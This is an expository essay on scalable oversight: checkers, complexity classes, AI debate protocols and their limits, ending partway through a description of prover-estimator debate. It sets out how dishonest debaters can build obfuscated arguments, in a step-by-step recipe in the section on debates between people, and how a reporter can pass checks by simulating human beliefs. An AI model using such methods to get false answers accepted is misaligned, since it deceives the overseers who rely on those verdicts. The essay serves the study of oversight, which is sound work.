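# Truth and verifiability in AI oversight proposals

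## What it means for a claim to be true and for a checker to accept it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used the phrase in 2016 for the problem of training AI systems with limited human supervision, and that Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis in 2022 to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that an oversight method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

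Researchers have proposed several ways to oversee AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants trained with human feedback help people judge harder work. Some researchers would have AI systems do research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and have people review the results. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what another model's internal state contains about the world. Proof-carrying code, an older idea from computer security, attaches a formal proof to a program, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Guaranteed safe AI would extend such proofs to AI systems acting in the physical world. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a leading laboratory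 using such protocols in production, so for now the support for them comes mostly from theory and experiment.

All of these proposals have an overseer, or checker, which is a person, model or program that accepts or rejects what an AI system produces, and all come with an argument that accepted outputs are safe to rely on. Acceptance is an event, such as a judge picking a winner, but whether a claim is true depends on how things are, whatever the judge picked.

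### Training by reward

Developers commonly train large AI models partly by reward. The model produces an answer, a scorer gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a person, a reward model that has learned to predict human judgements, or an AI system applying written principles, as in Constitutional AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. Some schemes score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this works well in mathematics, where one can verify single steps, but individual steps in open-ended work often have no right answer.

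Whoever does the scoring, truth enters the process only through the score. Suppose that the scorer gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Training then pushes up the probability of acceptance, which is a sum:

P(accepted) = P(accepted and true) + P(accepted and false)

Training rewards accepted answers without separating the true ones from the false ones. If persuasive falsehoods raise the acceptance rate more easily than better work does, training will favour them. Safety depends on few false answers being accepted, and measuring how many are requires an independent way of telling what is true, which people often lack on hard tasks. But where true answers are the easiest to get accepted, training for acceptance also trains for truth, and much of the work on scalable oversight tries to create those conditions.

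### A checker for composite numbers

A whole number is composite if it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The number 91 is composite, and anyone who doubts this can check it by multiplying 7 by 13. The pair (7, 13) is a certificate, meaning anything that someone offers a checker as grounds for accepting a claim. A proof, an argument, a debate transcript or a test result can also be a certificate.

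The checker for such pairs confirms that both numbers are greater than 1, multiplies them, and accepts if the product is the number claimed to be composite. It is sound, meaning that it accepts only true claims. No pair can make it accept the claim that 97 is composite, because 97 is prime. The checker is also complete, meaning that every true claim of this kind can be shown and accepted, because every composite number has a pair of factors greater than 1.

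Completeness, though, guarantees only that a certificate exists. Pierre de Fermat conjectured in the seventeenth century that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. Leonhard Euler refuted this in 1732 with a certificate, the factor 641 of the number for n = 5. For n = 24 the number, F24, has more than five million digits. *The twenty-fourth Fermat number is composite* (Crandall, Mayer and Papadopoulos, 2003) proved that F24 is composite without finding a factor, and as of December 2025 nobody had found one. A checker that demands factors will therefore reject the claim that F24 is composite until somebody finds one. The checker is still sound, but its rejection means that the claim has not been shown, not that it is false.

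The 2003 proof used another kind of certificate. By Pépin's theorem, F24 is prime exactly when 3 raised to the power (F24 − 1)/2 leaves the remainder F24 − 1 on division by F24. This calculation takes nearly 17 million successive squarings, and an error in one corrupts every later result. Crandall and colleagues ran independently written programs on two separate machines and got the same final remainder from both. They also stored intermediate results so that many other machines could each recheck one stretch of the computation using a different algorithm.

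Concluding that a claim is true because a checker accepts it requires a linking premise. For 91, the premise is only that the checker multiplies correctly. For F24, the premise is that Pépin's theorem holds, which mathematicians have proved, and that the machines computed correctly, which is supported by the agreement between their results. Arguments for AI oversight also have linking premises, but these are usually less certain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies one that several protocols share. These protocols break a hard question into subtasks and assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. The paper predicts that experts will still disagree on some subtasks.

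The last term is specification, the precise statement that the checker tests. If the factor checker did not require both numbers to exceed 1, it would accept 97 when given the pair (1, 97). It would still multiply correctly, and it would be sound for what it tests, which is that 97 is a product of two whole numbers. But every whole number is such a product, so the checker's acceptance would not show that 97 is composite.

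### Four ways acceptance and truth come apart

A checker can accept a false claim. One that compared only last digits would accept 7 and 13 as factors of 101, which is prime. A human judge who accepts a false claim because the argument for it is fluent makes the same kind of mistake. These mistakes are a direct danger to safety because people will act on the accepted claim, and training by reward makes the danger worse because it selects for whatever the checker accepts. The standard worry in work on eliciting latent knowledge is the human simulator, a reporter that answers with what a person would believe and so passes every check that relies on that person's beliefs.

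A true claim may also have no certificate the checker can use. The factor checker can't help someone show that 97 is prime, since no pair of numbers could show it. In other cases a certificate exists but nobody can find it, as with the factors of F24. In both cases, the usual result is that a correct answer or a safe program goes unused.

Rejecting a claim can sometimes be harmful, contrary to what that verdict assumes. Suppose a company will deploy a system unless a reviewer demonstrates a flaw in it. The claim that needs a certificate is then "this system has a flaw", so the company will deploy a flawed system if nobody can demonstrate the flaw. Debate can have this structure, because a debater may win when the opponent fails to point out an error. Obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can find in practice, are therefore a safety problem and not just an inconvenience.

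Finally, the checker may test a specification that is not the property people want. If the specification is stricter than the property, the checker rejects some good cases but accepts no bad ones. For example, a factor checker that required odd factors would reject 4, but every number it accepted would still be composite. If the specification is looser than the property, or about something else, the checker can apply it without error and still accept cases it was meant to reject.

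Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) says the worry about Lean-verified proofs is that someone may encode a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the intended one, and not that Lean has bugs. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) has a proof of about 35,000 lines, which Lean checks. A reader can trust the result without reading the proof, but someone still has to read the 13-line statement and judge whether its meaning matches the title.

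The mismatch between a claim and the statement a checker accepts can be mild. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found a faster method for a famous search problem, and reported a Lean-verified statement of the result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than OpenAI's paper gives.

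People may want more from an AI system than true claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* distinguishes honesty, a guarantee about the claim being assessed, from safety, a property of the whole interaction. A protocol that guarantees honesty does not necessarily make the interaction safe.

### How hard it is to find a certificate, and how hard to check one

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is a rough stand-in for "feasible". NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check within such a limit. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in a grid can be painstaking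 but checking a completed one takes seconds.

Whether P and NP are the same class is still an open question, though most computer scientists believe they differ. Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if they were the same, one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. Certificates that exist but cannot be found would become much rarer. The gap between the two classes is already narrower than many had supposed, because Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was a conjecture about how slow any method must be for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false meets a list of conditions. However, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for the same family of problems tries every possibility on any input with fewer than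 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it saves no searching on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP. A typical problem in PSPACE is to determine who wins a game of limited length when both sides play perfectly. The first player wins if they have a move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on until they win. A winning strategy has to cover every possible sequence of replies, so when written out in full it can be too long for any checker to read.

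Interactive proofs let a verifier test a claim it can't check directly by asking the prover questions. In a textbook example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the verifier good reason to believe the claim, even though the verifier still can't see the difference in colour.

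The general definition in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) permits two error rates, ε_c for wrongly rejecting a true claim and ε_s for wrongly accepting a false one.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts the intended prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it faces.

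In the game with the balls, ε_c is 0 and ε_s is one in 2^20. By design, completeness needs only one cooperative prover, while soundness has to hold against all provers, including ones nobody has thought of. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier with feasible computing time and access to random numbers can check every claim in PSPACE in this way.

Soundness in this sense is hard to achieve when the verifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish low average error from low worst-case error, using the example of a weak system that checks code written by a strong one. A verifier with low average error may correctly judge nearly all the code it checks and still make mistakes that a prover can exploit.

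Several of the arguments for debate concern an equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Proving that the accepted answer is true at equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach that equilibrium, and each game requires a separate proof. Hammond and Adam-Day studied a simple game in which a prover sends a single message and a verifier decides. They showed that for some problems that have a valid proof system, being at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

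### The substitution test

A reader can test any proposal by replacing "true" with "accepted" at each step of its safety argument and finding the step that no longer follows.

Suppose an AI system has written a program, and someone argues for running it like this:

1. The system reports that the program cannot delete the user's files.
2. The report is true.
3. So running the program will not delete the user's files.

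With "accepted" in the second line, the third no longer follows, because the checker could accept the report and the program could still delete a file. The argument needs a linking premise, that the checker accepts such a report only if the program really cannot delete files. Once this premise is stated, a reader can check whether the proposal contains it and what evidence supports it. The test does not show that the premise is false. Applied to the number 91, it reveals the assumption that the checker can multiply, which is uncontroversial.

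Some arguments still hold after the substitution. One is "The computer runs only programs whose proofs the checker accepts; the checker rejected this proof; so the computer will not run this program," which is only about acceptance. Arguments that don't rely on the report also still hold. For example, if the program runs on a machine that has only a copy of the files and no connection to the originals, the originals are safe from it whether or not the report is true. This argument depends instead on the premise that the machine is set up that way.

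## Debate as first proposed: right answers under perfect play

Some work is too hard for a person to judge, let alone do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on such work by having two of them argue in front of a person. Someone who would never find the flaw in a long answer may recognise it once a critic points it out. The critic can also be wrong, so the other system replies, and the two continue until they reach a point simple enough for the person to settle.

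### The game

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debaters don't list every consideration, such as beaches and weather, and one who drops a line of argument, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. Each debate therefore follows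 a single path through all the arguments the two could have had. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who can't assess two professionals' moves can still count the score at the end and learn which player is probably better.

Debates are mainly for training. Copies of one model can play both sides, and training rewards winning. After training, the authors consider it enough to stop after the second step, when the model has given its answer. The user then receives an answer without a debate or a judge's review, and has to rely on training having favoured honest answers.

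Whether training debaters to win also trains them to tell the truth depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, liars should expect to lose. The authors state this linking premise openly and say that its truth in any particular setting is an empirical matter. If it does hold, they also hope that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that training can find something close to an equilibrium, and that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

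### From "there exists" and "for all" to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues studied what such a game could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, the limit on steps that defines the class P. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power and asked which yes-or-no questions the game can settle as the number of statements grows.

- With no statements, the judge answers the question q alone by computing H(q). This covers the class P.
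- With one statement, Alice offers x and the judge checks it. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x) = 1, where ∃ means "there exists". This is NP, and x is a certificate.
- With two statements, Alice offers x and Bob replies with y. Alice can win if she has an x that survives every reply, so the condition is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀ means "for all". This class is one step above NP.
- With more statements, the two symbols keep alternating: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

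If the number of statements may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, formulas of the last kind cover all of PSPACE. This is a textbook result, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to work by Chandra and co-authors in 1981. The debate theorem follows almost immediately. For any problem in PSPACE, we can choose H so that the formula is true exactly when the answer is yes. Alice chooses the values that follow "there exists", and Bob chooses those that follow "for all". Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can force a win if it is false. The debater on the side of the truth therefore wins under perfect play, so the winner's identity gives the answer.

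For oversight, the important step is how debate handles "for all". The formula covers every reply Bob could make, but an actual debate contains only one, and the judge computes H once, on the statements the debaters made. That one reply can stand in for all the others only because a perfect Bob would have picked a winning reply if there was one.

### Counting the primes up to 64

Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example of a problem debate can settle. Alice states how many primes there are in a range, then divides the range into two halves and states a count for each. Her two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and they continue until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

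Suppose Alice says that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64. There are really 18. The debate could run as follows.

| Round | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32: 11 | 33–64: 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48: 4 | 49–64: 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–56: 1 | 57–64: 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 4 | 57–60: 2 | 61–64: 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
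| 5 | 57–58: 1 | 59–60: 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 6 | 57: 1 | 58: 0 | 0 and 0 | 57 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 19, and Alice loses.

Suppose Bob makes one mistake. In round 3 he picks 49–56, where Alice has correctly claimed one prime. Alice can now win by telling the truth. She says that 49–52 contains no primes and 53–56 contains one, and Bob picks 53–56. She says that 53–54 contains one and 55–56 none, and Bob picks 53–54. Finally she says that 53 is prime and 54 is not, and Bob picks 53. The judge confirms that 53 is prime, so Alice wins and the false total of 19 stands.

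The judge made no mistake in the sums or in the test of 53, but tested only one of the 64 numbers. The rest of the conclusion depends on Bob having made all six choices correctly. If he had chosen at random against an Alice who made exactly one of the two halves false each time, his chance of catching her would have been 1 in 64.

A win for Bob doesn't prove that Alice's total is wrong, either. Suppose Alice correctly says 18 but by mistake splits it into 12 for the lower half and 6 for the upper. Both subtotals are wrong, so Bob can win by challenging either one, and the judge then rejects a correct total. The judge's conclusion about the total is therefore reliable only if the loser played well.

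For 64 numbers, the judge could skip the debate and test them all. Debate becomes useful for a larger problem, such as counting the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, a 61-digit number. It would need 200 rounds, after which the judge would test a single number. But the debaters would still have to do the counting, because Bob has to know which half is false each time, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

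The authors write that no practical system can play perfectly, so what matters is play that comes close. They hope such play will stay honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could go in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies for lack of practice, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The halving method also fails on simulations that involve chance, even if Bob makes no mistakes. To check a long simulation, Alice states its result at the end and at the midpoint, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step. But if every step includes random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose noise that looks plausible at each step but adds up to an extremely unlikely outcome, which leaves Bob with no false step to point to.

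### Correct at the optimum, or checkable by a person

The theorem shows that a judge can set up the game so that perfect players give right answers to any question in PSPACE. A stricter standard would require that the judge can confirm an answer from the transcript without assuming anything about the players. Only NP questions meet this standard, because a judge who trusts neither debater needs a certificate that settles the answer by itself. Irving and colleagues make the same distinction in their abstract, saying that direct judging answers only NP questions. Complexity theorists generally believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

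Shamir's 1992 theorem does not remove this limit for AI oversight, even though it covers all of PSPACE with a single prover that the verifier does not trust. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why. Shamir's method works on a computation written out as explicit mathematics. It fails if some steps query a black box, which one can question but not look inside, and a person's judgement is a black box in this sense. The debate theorem still holds with a black box because its proof doesn't depend on the judge's inner workings.

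The second debater makes this possible, but also makes debate depend on good play. A debate judge is protected against a lying Alice only while a capable Bob opposes her, whereas Shamir's verifier is protected against every prover. Chen and colleagues write that debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives to debate, one of which is truthful. They think these assumptions may be unrealistic, and have built single-prover protocols for some computations that consult a black box, such as those whose result would not change if a small fraction of the box's answers were wrong. They also cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can cover every computation that consults a black box, so debate may still have a role where their method doesn't apply.

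### The experiment with six pixels

The 2018 paper contains one experiment with AI debaters, on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise a digit from six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. This network then judged debates between two AI debaters who could see the whole image. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge had six. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

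The honest debater won an image only by beating all nine possible lies, and did so on 88.9% of the images with six pixels. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the debates. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

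The debaters in this experiment were search programs, not trained models. They simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, which is as close to perfect play as the authors could get. The authors also assigned the honest role to one side. So the experiment shows that a strong honest player usually beats a strong liar in this game, but it doesn't test whether training would produce honest players. Many of the successful lies passed a 5 off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The authors think these lies worked because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest side couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

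A liar in this game could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any. Irving and colleagues treat this as a condition for debate in general, that what the debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie. Debating whether a coin landed heads, for example, is useless if the judge never sees the coin. They also played an informal version among people, in which the debaters talked freely about a photograph of a cat or a dog and could each show the judge one pixel, and found that lying was extremely difficult. If Alice falsely says that some pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so by leaving it hidden he concedes the point. But this works only because a debater can end the argument by revealing a true pixel. In many of the debates people want to hold about AI systems' work, the last statement is another claim in words, and whether it is accepted depends on the human judge, whose biases also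 worry Irving and colleagues.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Even if debaters play perfectly, a human judge might not have time to read everything they write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) showed that the judge needs to read very little. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly. For problems in PSPACE, this number grows only as fast as log n, where n is the length of the question. The same is true for a slightly larger class, in which the judge also gets a fixed set of notes for each question length, but not for any problem outside that class.

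The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every intermediate result of the calculation that the judge would otherwise have to do. Bob points to one result that doesn't follow from the two it depends on. The judge reads Bob's choice and those three results, then checks whether the step is right. If the calculation has m intermediate results, reading Bob's choice takes log₂ m bits and reading the three results takes three more. For a million results, that is about 23 bits.

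Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This figure is a little low. Twenty is the logarithm of a million, and by their formula the total rises if the judge's calculation is longer than the question. For a calculation with a trillion intermediate results, the judge would need to read about 43 bits. That is still very little, so the judge's reading time would not be the obstacle if the debaters were perfect.

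But the judge can skip the other results only because Bob has examined them. If Alice includes one false result and Bob points to a correct one, the judge will find nothing wrong and accept her conclusion, just as in the prime game. *AI safety via debate* describes its debaters as "all-powerful" and lists what happens with computationally limited ones as an open problem.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) introduced a related theorem, in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, by imagining a busy voter who hears only a few random sound bites of a debate between two candidates. They proved that any problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which a judge can decide the answer from a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the question is. The number stays fixed because it counts only bits of the debate, not any bits of the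 question that the judge reads. Their definition requires the judge's decision to be correct with high probability "under the best strategies" of both players.

### How later papers describe the theorem

The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge so that optimal play solves it. The abstract also limits its claim to debate "with optimal play".

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) summarise the same theorem differently in the introduction to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They write that the 2018 paper proved that "a computationally limited human can accurately judge" the solutions to much harder problems by watching a structured debate between two powerful AI systems. This summary leaves out optimal play, replaces the polynomial-time algorithm, which never errs, with a human, and attributes the accuracy to that human. Later in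 the paper, they do say that the original proposal assumed debaters without computational limits, and they call this assumption "too-strong".

The February 2026 paper changes its wording between the theorem and its discussion. The introduction says that debate with unbounded debaters can decide problems in PSPACE. In complexity theory, to decide a problem is to give the right answer for every input, and with perfect debaters the judge does so. The discussion of oversight says that all problems debate can decide "can be verified" with about log n queries. These queries give the judge twenty or so bits, which show only that one step is right. The answer follows if Bob could not have found a worse step, but a reader could easily take "verified" to mean that the bits alone show the answer is right.

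This doesn't affect the mathematics. Complexity theorists routinely call the judge in such games a verifier, and both papers state elsewhere that the 2018 result depends on debaters with unlimited computing power. The risk is to readers who read only the summaries, because a safety argument that cites one of them can accidentally lose its linking premise. In October 2026, Li and colleagues described the result more plainly, saying only that the 2018 protocol works for computationally unbounded provers.

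"AI safety via debate" (2018) is more cautious than some later descriptions of it. It calls its central claim empirical, says that its complexity arguments "are analogies only", and does not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. It also acknowledges that its model has judges who never err and debaters with unlimited computing power. It concludes from the theorem that the judge's feedback need not, in theory, limit what trained systems can do.

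Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question whether the 2018 theorem means that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, since a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. They also think AI systems' main advantage over people is more likely to be having learned facts about the world that people haven't than having more computing power. In their model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides from the verdicts. They constructed problems on which debaters who play against each other never learn to give the right answers, although debaters who cooperate learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. These constructed cases don't show how often training would fail in practice, but they show that the 2018 theorem, which assumes debaters who already play perfectly, cannot by itself establish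 that training by debate will produce such debaters.

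## Debate between limited debaters: flaws that nobody can find

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with imperfect players by having people take all the roles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* (2020) that the team wanted evaluators to get correct and helpful answers from experts on subjects the evaluators did not know. One debater argued for the right answer to a question, the other for a wrong one, and a non-expert judge picked the winner.

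The team fixed several flaws in the game but could not fix one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so they know that some step is wrong, but neither can identify it.

### Debates between people

The questions were physics puzzles that confuse most people but have clear answers, on topics such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In early debates, dishonest players dodged questions or used ambiguous words and decided later what they had meant. The team therefore made debaters state their case as a list of claims, then narrow the debate to one disputed claim at a time. It also added cross-examination. With AI debaters, an opponent can question a copy of a debater saved when it made a statement, so later arguments can't influence the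 copy's answers. With people, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point answered instead.

Paid online workers were careless judges. The team tested candidates and kept those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the puzzle themselves.

Even with these rules, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The recipe goes roughly like this:

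1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would help your answer if the judge granted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat.

After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that make a false answer easy to defend.

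A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is hard to find. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims (1) A, and (2) if A, then F. Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first is false. Nobody knows which one it is, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater can split both claims again in the same way using new unsettled statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After 14 rounds of splitting, there are 16,384 claims, and only one is false.

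The physics arguments were smaller but similar. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaws except by reading every step. Honest arguments could also be long. Two that they expanded less than halfway already had about 30 steps each. The two sides' largest disagreement about any endpoint was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater. These cases show that skilled people can build such arguments, but not how often the arguments would succeed. Barnes said in the comments that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

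### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large secret primes. Suppose two debaters are asked whether it is composite. The honest debater answers that it is, based on a primality test, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater answers that it is prime. He picks a smaller number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. He chooses X so that the two claims look equally doubtful.

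The honest debater knows that at least one part is false. If she always knew which, she could narrow the search to a factor of RSA-2048, the way Bob narrowed his to 57 in the prime-counting game. She can't do that, so she can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof. Checking steps at random is unlikely to help the judge, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

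Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in her proof would be much easier than factoring, so failing to find one is good evidence for the proof. They saw no such difference in the physics arguments.

### Why limited debaters bring debate back to MA

The class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is like NP except that the checker can toss coins and make occasional mistakes. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if a feasible checker exists such that:

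- when the answer is yes, some certificate makes the checker accept with probability greater than 2/3;
- when the answer is no, the checker accepts every certificate with probability less than 1/3.

The certificate must be short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are in P, meaning they are limited to a feasible number of steps, we can trust only conclusions in MA. They had hoped for far more, because a debate follows only one path through an argument, so the whole argument could be exponentially long. But an honest debater who can't tell which path leads to the flaw has to search for it. If she has enough computing power to search the whole argument, the debaters could have written it all down for a checker to read.

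Checking a random sample of steps is unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find it 1% of the time, and would have to check 5,000 to find it half the time. Sampling works much better on robust arguments. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 500 steps were false, 100 random checks would catch a false step in more than 99% of the cases where the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. An expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

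### Treating people as an oracle

Later theorems include human judgement as an oracle, a black box O that answers single questions and whose answers count as correct. A checking procedure M, such as a set of written instructions, can consult O along the way. The correct answer to a question x is then yes exactly when there is a proof y that M accepts with the oracle's help:

x has the answer yes ⇔ ∃y M^O(x, y) = 1

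Under this definition, therefore, a claim is true exactly when it can be checked. If a claim is true in the ordinary sense but has no proof that people would accept, the answer counts as "no". The theorems on prover-estimator debate also require a checkable proof of every "no", so they do not cover such a claim.

This definition lets researchers ask precisely whether a judge who asks the oracle only a few questions can reach the verdict that unlimited questioning would reach. They can count human judgements separately from computing steps, and a proof that treats people as a black box doesn't need a theory of how people think. But the theorems can't show that the verdict is true in the ordinary sense without the further premise that the human oracle is right.

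The model also leaves out knowledge that AI systems have and people can't readily check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a system that has learned shortcuts from its training data. In principle, people could follow a longer version of its reasoning, but that version might be much too long to write. For example, if the length of the human version is the square of the system's, a million steps become a trillion.

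### Doubly-efficient debate: writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write everything down. As in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Bob points to one step and the judge checks only that step. Here, when a step needs human judgement, Alice also writes down the answer she expects from the oracle, and the judge asks the oracle at most one question.

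For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs only about T log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob can check the argument line by line, so he doesn't have to guess where the flaw is. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors one at a time, Alice would have to write more than 10³⁰⁸ lines.

An honest Alice also has to write out her whole argument, so the protocol can't solve problems outside MA. Barnes made a similar point in 2020, when a commenter suggested having both debaters write up their arguments in full. She replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

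People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and a second protocol allows for this. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to what she predicted.

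The number of ratings is independent of the argument's length but grows with the square of K, which measures how much small changes in the oracle's answers can change the result. With K = 1 and the constants printed in the protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings. A version proved in Lean has different constants. K can be as large as T in a fragile argument, in which case the protocol saves nothing.

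To avoid writing everything out, the debaters could break a claim into subclaims and expand only the one that Bob disputes, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible defence in which Bob sets Alice a trap. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she claims to know that there are none, he can prove her wrong. The trap works only if Bob can produce problems that look just like the real ones but whose answers he secretly knows. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, where producing such a problem is too hard.

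### Prover-estimator debate: doubt without finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only states probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones.
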